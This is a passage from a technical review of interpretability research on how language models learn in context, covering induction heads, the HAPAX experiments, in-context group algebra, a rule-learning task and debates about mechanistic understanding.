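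In their models with 130 million and 500 million parameters, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had the higher early peaks in induction. It also had 12 heads with at least some copying ability, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward copies. The model trained only on ordinary text did best on Todd and colleagues' tasks, but this can't show that stronger induction fails to help, because the snippets didn't clearly make induction stronger at that size.

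Sabry and Belz added copying practice but did not filter repetition out of the ordinary text. Chen and colleagues removed training samples that encourage induction, and in-context learning got worse. This result need not contradict HAPAX, because they measured in-context learning by loss at later tokens, which could worsen even if abstractive abilities developed normally.

Induction scores still rose noticeably when training ignored a random 95% of the samples. Almost any ordinary text seems to teach some copying, so it would be hard to prevent induction by filtering out a few documents.

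### How much the HAPAX result rules out

Models can acquire the abstractive abilities that Şahin and colleagues tested without the abrupt arrival of strong induction heads. The HAPAX models had no such transition and still acquired those abilities at the usual time. They also developed function-vector heads and concept induction heads, and removing the function-vector heads damaged abstractive performance, as it does in ordinary models.

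HAPAX didn't eliminate induction, so a weaker form of the stepping-stone view is still possible, in which the later mechanisms may depend on only a little copying. One strong prefix-matching head remained, and the model could still continue some random sequences. The shortfall in copying accuracy also shrank during training, from 86% at step 5,000 to 66% at the end.

Some of this remaining induction may not need a reward. Şahin and colleagues took a partly trained model with a previous-token head in an early layer, and inserted that layer's output into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The scores are small, but several of the affected heads became leading prefix-matching heads in the trained models. Some heads apparently start with a slight tendency to match prefixes, which appears once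 they receive information about the previous token. Models probably need that information for other purposes anyway, such as combining the tokens of a split word.

Another gap is that HAPAX ignores only exact repeats, so a model could still learn from near-repeats such as "National" with and without a space in front. A stricter version also ignored tokens that followed a similar pair, which removed 52.5% of the training signal. With this version, copying of random sequences fell by 89%. Accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% with the target excluded, both below the ordinary model.

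This could mean that approximate matching contributes to abstractive abilities, as we would expect from Olsson and colleagues' broader definition of induction, or that the model did worse because it lost about half its training signal. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no control that ignored a random 52.5% of positions. Translation still improved, from 4.3% in the ordinary model to 7.9%.

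A model that can't rely on copying may also use a different mechanism. When Şahin and colleagues removed just two previous-token heads from the ordinary model, accuracy fell almost to zero. The HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually as they removed more of these heads, so it seems to spread the computation across more of them. HAPAX shows that abstractive abilities can develop without strong copying. Ordinary models might still build these abilities from copying because it is already available, and Yin and Steinhardt's observation that some heads change function fits this well.

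The scale of the experiment also limits what we can conclude from it. An average of about 20% is low, and on some tasks both models did poorly. The ordinary model gave the right antonym 0.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 2.2%. When scores are similar but this close to zero, we can tell very little from them about whether an ability survived.

The main comparison also used a single random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The two further pairs of runs used different seeds and gave similar results, but they also used different hardware and a different number format. Barez and colleagues report that abilities usually emerge at similar stages in repeated runs, although a few runs differ substantially. The 2.8-billion-parameter pair is somewhat reassuring, since its HAPAX model scored 25.2% on standard prompts, against 23.0% for the other model, and 30.3% against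 18.4% with the target excluded.

The length of training may matter more. The main runs stopped at step 19,900, only a little past the step where function-vector heads appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's models and about 14% of the way through a full Pythia run. Abilities that develop later could depend on copying in ways these runs were too short to reveal.

### Experiments that could decide the rest

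The easiest next step is to trace the function-vector heads in the HAPAX model back through training. This doesn't require training a new model, because Şahin and colleagues saved their models every 100 steps and have released checkpoints. If those heads never scored high on induction, function-vector heads don't have to start as induction heads. If they went through a weaker induction stage first, Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture would still be a serious possibility.

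A more demanding experiment would vary the weight of copyable tokens in the loss, for example by setting it to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of normal. If abstractive abilities depend on copying, they should appear later in training as the weight falls. If they appear at the same step at every weight, the dependence is weak or absent.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) showed that this kind of reweighting can work in a model with 3 million parameters. Suppressing induction tokens during training almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving those tokens extra weight made the heads form sooner and more strongly. A model that small is unlikely to have many abstractive abilities to test, so the experiment would have to be repeated in much larger models.

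Those larger models would need several seeds each and training well past step 16,000. They would also need control runs that ignore the same number of random positions throughout training, and tasks where almost every question has a different answer, so that neither repeating nor avoiding a label could raise the score. Suppressing previous-token heads separately would also help. If that delayed abstractive abilities but suppressing induction heads did not, those abilities would depend on first learning the first half of the copying circuit, which HAPAX left largely in place, rather than the whole circuit.

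## What a correct answer reveals about the computation behind it

The HAPAX model and its ordinary counterpart scored similarly on abstractive tasks even though they differed greatly in copying, but both models could also draw on facts learned in training. Two studies of small models, from December 2025 and November 2026, avoid this problem by using tokens with no fixed meaning.

### Products of letters whose meanings change

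Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers to work out products in finite groups. A finite group is a finite set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Every group has an identity element that leaves the others unchanged (12 on the clock), and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The rule must also be associative, meaning $(xy)z$ equals $x(yz)$.

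Each prompt lists up to 200 facts such as "cl = p", which means that c combined with l gives p, and the model has to complete the last one. The letters get new meanings in every prompt, so d can be the identity in one and an ordinary element in the next. The model therefore can't learn a fixed meaning for d during training. The main model has four layers with eight heads each, and the groups have three to ten elements.

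Here is a shortened version of one prompt:

$$kb = i,\quad dc = c,\quad cl = p,\quad dp = p,\quad en = e,\quad dp = \;?$$

A model can get the correct answer, p, in two ways. It can copy p from the earlier "dp = p", or it can infer from "dc = c" that d is the identity, so combining d with p must give p. Both methods produce the same output, but only the second still works if we delete the earlier "dp = p".

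To see how often each method could work, the researchers wrote programs for five rules and ran them in order, each on the prompts that the earlier rules had failed to solve:

| Rule | Ordinary prompts | Held-out prompts with no fact to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the same product | 67.9% | 0% |
| Commutative copying (using "pd" to answer "dp") | 12.1% | 0% |
| Recognising the identity | 4.2% | 28.7% |
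| Cancellation (eliminating impossible answers) | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity (chaining several products) | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All five rules | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Trained model's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

These figures are areas under a curve over context length, so they are roughly averages across prompt lengths. The two kinds of copying could solve 80% of the ordinary prompts. Their share grows with length, from about 45% of questions at 50 facts to 90% at 200, because a group with ten elements has only 100 different products. The model does more than copy, since it still reached 87.3% on the held-out prompts, where copying can't supply the answer. Someone who tested it only on long ordinary prompts could easily miss this.

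The percentages for the rules show how many prompts the rules could solve, not whether the model uses them. The model solved only about 60% of prompts designed to require associativity when they contained 50 facts, and 40% when they contained 200. It probably doesn't solve every case in the associativity row that way, so the close match between the last two rows somewhat overstates how well the five rules explain the model's performance. Finding out how the model solves these prompts requires intervening on its computation.

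### One copying head with two effects

A single head in the last layer does nearly all the copying. When Todd and colleagues inserted its output from a prompt with a copyable answer into a prompt without one, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head does the commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48. It attends to the answer of the matching earlier fact and raises that letter's logit, much like an induction head that matches two letters instead of one.

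The head promotes the answer it attends to even when that answer is wrong. Order matters in some groups, such as the rotations and reflections of a square, so knowing "cl" doesn't determine "lc". In tests of commutative copying on such groups, the letter that the head promoted most matched the letter it attended to in 97% of cases, but matched the right answer in only 32.5%. The researchers also added a false fact, "kc = j", to a prompt that contained the true "kc = f". The head attended to both answers and promoted both.

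Recognising the identity element takes two heads. For the question "dp", one head raises the logits of both d and p. The copying head attends to earlier facts such as "dc = c" and lowers the logit of d, so p ends up with the higher logit. When copying, this same head raises the logit of the letter it finds, so an experimenter who had only seen it copy would not have predicted that it lowers a logit here.

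The researchers tested this account on questions that did not involve the identity. They shifted the last attention layer's output in the direction that distinguishes identity questions from others, and the model then answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. It gave the two letters nearly equal logits. When the researchers also inserted a false fact that marked the left-hand letter as the identity, the model chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. When they marked the right-hand letter instead, the model chose the left-hand letter 79.6% of the time.

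### Finding an answer by elimination

Cancellation looks least like copying. Suppose the prompt contains these facts (an invented example):

$$ba = b,\quad bb = c,\quad cc = a,\quad dd = c,\quad bc = \;?$$

The facts connect a, b, c and d, so the answer should be one of these four. In a group, combining b with two different elements gives two different results. So "ba = b" rules out b as the answer to "bc", and "bb = c" rules out c. The fact "cc = a" rules out a, because "cc" and "bc" both have c on the right. Only d remains, although no earlier fact gives d as an answer.

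The trained model seems to do something similar with several heads. One head puts 74% of its attention on the answers of earlier facts that share the question's left letter, and lowers the logits of those answers. Another does the same for the right letter, with 57% of its attention. Both heads look up earlier answers as an induction head does, but an induction head raises the logits of the tokens it finds.

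Quasigroups are a good test of whether this is a general rule. A quasigroup's multiplication table contains each symbol exactly once in every row and column, so elimination is valid, but a quasigroup need not be associative or have an identity. The model had never seen one in training, and its accuracy never rose above 50% on questions it could not answer by copying. But on questions where elimination left a single answer, its accuracy reached up to 100% with about 50 facts.

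Todd and colleagues argue that identity recognition and cancellation differ in kind from approximate copying, because they depend on relations between letters that the model works out from the prompt alone. A defender of the copying account could fairly describe each individual head as performing a lookup, but copying whatever followed the most similar earlier question would give the wrong answer to "bc". To answer correctly, the model has to combine several lookups and use them to exclude letters.

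The order of learning also bears on whether abstract abilities depend on copying. The model first learned which letters belong to the same group and began to promote both letters of a question, and then it learned to copy. Identity recognition and cancellation improved only after that, and associativity came last. The researchers think these abilities build on copying, but the order can't establish that, and parts of the mechanisms for identity recognition and cancellation were present before copying.

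### A rule learned from scratch

Li and Webb trained models with GPT-2 Small's architecture only on a shorter version of the ABA and ABB task, with one complete example per prompt. The correct answer is "ks" after "iac ilege iac ks ixe" and "ixe" after "iac ilege ilege ks ixe".

These models developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule by a rotation. Early layers stored "ks" and "ixe" in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position, one for role A and one for role B. Later layers moved the correct token into the part that determines the output.

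A simplified picture shows how a rotation can do this. Let $t_{\text{ks}}$ and $t_{\text{ixe}}$ be vectors for the two tokens, let $U_A$ and $U_B$ place a vector in the A part or the B part, and suppose that the output reads only the B part. For an ABB prompt, "ixe" is already there. For an ABA prompt, a quarter turn puts "ks" there instead:

$$U_A\, t_{\text{ks}} + U_B\, t_{\text{ixe}} \;\longrightarrow\; U_B\, t_{\text{ks}} - U_A\, t_{\text{ixe}}$$

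Some of the evidence for the rotation comes from classifiers that Li and Webb trained on one rule and tested on the other. The classifiers tracked a token's role in the first five of the 12 layers, and whether the token was the right answer from the eighth layer on.

To test whether a representation of the rule controlled the answer, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They then swapped one average for the other in every layer $\ell$ while the model processed a new ABA prompt:

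$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \bar{z}_\ell^{\,\text{ABA}} + \bar{z}_\ell^{\,\text{ABB}}$$

The tokens stay the same, so a model that relies on this representation should now answer "ixe" instead of "ks". The flip rate is the share of prompts, counting swaps in both directions, on which the model gives the other rule's answer.

### The same accuracy with a different flip rate

Li and Webb then made a shortcut available by tying tokens to roles. In the most extreme version, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. The model can then answer without comparing any tokens. If the third token always has role A, it can answer with the fourth token, and otherwise with the fifth.

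Accuracy on new prompts of the usual kind stayed near 100% regardless of how many tokens the researchers tied to roles. But the flip rate fell from 98% when they tied none to nearly zero when they tied all of them. The change in computation therefore didn't show up in ordinary accuracy.

A behavioural test did reveal it. The researchers swapped the roles of the two halves of the vocabulary, so tokens that had always been A became B, and the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test if all their tokens had been tied to roles in training, while models with larger vocabularies passed regardless.

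Two details weaken the flip-rate result a little. Li and Webb measured flip rates on prompts with swapped roles, so the measurements are less independent of the behavioural test than they look. In another experiment, models with 100 tokens and no ties to roles had a flip rate of only 5% when their accuracy first reached 95%. That is hard to reconcile with 98% unless the two figures come from different stages of training, which is possible because the flip rate in such models rose sharply much later.

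That late rise is good evidence because it occurs within a single model. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the standard model reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. For a long time the model solved the task by some statistical method, and then it switched to representing the rule, with almost no change in accuracy.

A two-layer model with about half a million parameters, compared with the larger model's 86 million, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. If so, the larger model's early success came from that less general computation.

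Li and Webb also trained a plain MLP on the task, giving it all the tokens as one long vector. An MLP has no attention heads, so it can't contain an induction head or a symbol abstraction head. Its flip rate was still 100% in all five runs, and it responded to tied roles in the same way as the transformer, although it needed about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy.

The flip rate shows that something in the model represents the rule and controls the answer, but not which mechanism computes it. How the MLP computes it is still unknown. The prompts are also all five tokens long, which suits an MLP with a fixed-size input much better than ordinary text, whose length varies.

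### Complexity in the prompt

These cases are reasons not to infer a complex computation from an impressive answer. Herbert Simon made a similar point about an ant on a beach in "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The ant's path home looks complicated because it turns aside for pebbles and climbs steep slopes at an angle, but the complexity comes mostly from the beach. A machine of the same size with a few simple rules for getting past obstacles might leave much the same track.

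Complexity in a language model's output can come from the prompt rather than from the model's computation, as it does when a simple lookup rule repeats a random string. This also applies to most of the algebra prompts with 200 facts, because they already contain the answer.

Simon called the claim about the ant an empirical hypothesis, which we should test by checking whether simple rules account for the behaviour. The five programs for the algebra task provide such a test. Copying accounts for the model's behaviour on most of the ordinary prompts but on none of the held-out ones, so the model is more complicated than its behaviour on ordinary prompts requires.

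Simon extended the hypothesis to human thinking and proposed treating a person's memory as part of the environment. Treating a language model's weights the same way is risky, because nearly any model will look simple if everything in its weights, including the answer "Cairo", counts as environment. The comparison is most useful when the structure is in the prompt, where an experimenter can change it and observe the effect.

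The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) objected that Simon mistook a deliberate distortion of reality for a complete account of it. Simon had accepted that ants are complex at the level of cells, but thought this might not matter for their behaviour. In a language model, the finer detail often matters, because earlier layers may perform most of the computation for approximate matching.

### Simple parts in a larger whole

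It is equally mistaken to conclude from one simple component that the whole computation is simple. The algebra model's copying head has by far the largest effect on copyable prompts, which make up most of the model's training data, but calling the model a copier would leave out how it answers other prompts.

A strong induction head does not show how much a model gains from its context. All eight models in *Reading Without a Reader* had a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.87. The correlation between each model's highest score and its benefit from context was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

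Large models often combine simple methods to get a more accurate result than any one of them would give. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. A researcher who found only the rough estimate might wrongly dismiss the answer as a guess.

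Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for concluding that a model lacks a reliable method because one of the parts involved is a crude shortcut. They also warn against a "localisation fallacy", which is concluding that a model is unreliable in cases where it doesn't use the reliable circuit researchers have found for a task. Another circuit may do the same job. They cite a study of GPT-2 in which twenty searches for a small circuit that could perform a task alone found several circuits with little overlap.

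### When a mechanism counts as understanding

Queloz and Beckmann developed these ideas from an earlier paper about what mechanisms can tell us about understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding, where one internal feature stands for the same thing across different descriptions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
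- State-of-the-world understanding, where a model connects such features into facts, or keeps track of a changing situation.
- Principled understanding, where a compact circuit replaces many memorised facts with the rule behind them.

In their view, the standard induction head doesn't reach the third level, because its procedure is general but doesn't embody a principle that connects facts. Their main example of a model that does reach it is a small transformer trained to add numbers and start again from zero at 113, so that 55 plus 71 gives 13. It first memorised the sums in its training data. Later it learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles, which gave the right answer for new sums too.

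By this standard, cancellation in the algebra model looks like a modest case of principled understanding because it follows from a law that holds in every group, unlike copying "cl" to answer "lc", which gives the wrong answer whenever order matters.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to general rules, with little central control. Even success on a wide range of tasks can't show which of these mechanisms produced it. They don't conclude that models generally understand what they write, but in their later paper they propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if a sound mechanism for the task is active, applies to the case correctly and controls the output. Several mechanisms can meet this condition together.

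A sceptic can object that finding a structure inside a system does not show that the system understands it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the example of a climate model. A suitable program could detect jet streams in the model's simulated air, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

Beckmann and Queloz's reply draws on Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone. Simple linear classifiers can read the state of the board from its activations, and changing how the model represents a square makes it choose moves that are legal only on the altered board. This shows that the model uses the representation. But changing a jet stream would also change the climate model's forecast, so causal influence can't be the whole difference. Their reply also relies on how simply and systematically the model represents the board, and it is not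 obvious how simple and systematic a representation must be for understanding.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) raises a different problem. Mechanistic explanations depend on categories and labels that researchers supply. "Identity recognition" is one such label. It led to a prediction about false identity facts, and that prediction could have failed, so the explanation isn't arbitrary. But the label also influences what researchers look for, and their five rules left a few points of the algebra model's accuracy unexplained.

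### Tests that separate the explanations

Three kinds of test can distinguish computations that look the same on ordinary prompts:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every example whose answer the model could copy | That the model only copies | Recall from training, or a habit of avoiding earlier answers |
| Reverse an association the model saw in training | A fixed link between certain tokens and certain answers | Shortcuts that still work after the reversal |
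| Replace the internal representation of a rule | That the representation has no effect on the answer | How the model computes and applies it |

The target-excluded evaluation of the HAPAX models shows that avoiding repetition can help a model predict answers it can't copy, so getting those answers right doesn't establish how it computed them. Similarly, passing the reversed-role test doesn't prove that a model compares the tokens themselves. In the version of the ABA task where every token is tied to a role, a model could learn the two classes of token and answer with whichever of the last two tokens is in the same class as the third. It would still pass, because swapping the classes doesn't change which tokens share a class.

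Queloz and Beckmann cite a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews accurately, partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. Replacing a name with one linked to the opposite verdict often reversed the model's classification, even though the rest of the review stayed the same.

Wrong answers can also mislead, by suggesting that a model has no method for a task when it does. Queloz and Beckmann also describe language models that failed at balancing parentheses even though they contained mechanisms that did it reliably, because less reliable mechanisms outweighed them. When researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% in some cases.

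### Evidence from larger models

The largest models of known size in which researchers have studied these in-context mechanisms are the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Researchers have also examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. No 2026 study seems to have traced the copying circuit, function vectors or symbolic induction heads in a model known to have more than 70 billion parameters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most detailed circuit analyses involve small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

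Queloz and Beckmann argue that if a small transformer can form a general mechanism, a larger one should be able to as well, and they cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise better. But a model that can form a mechanism may not rely on it. In Li and Webb's comparison at a vocabulary of 50 tokens, it was the larger model that solved the task by a shortcut first.
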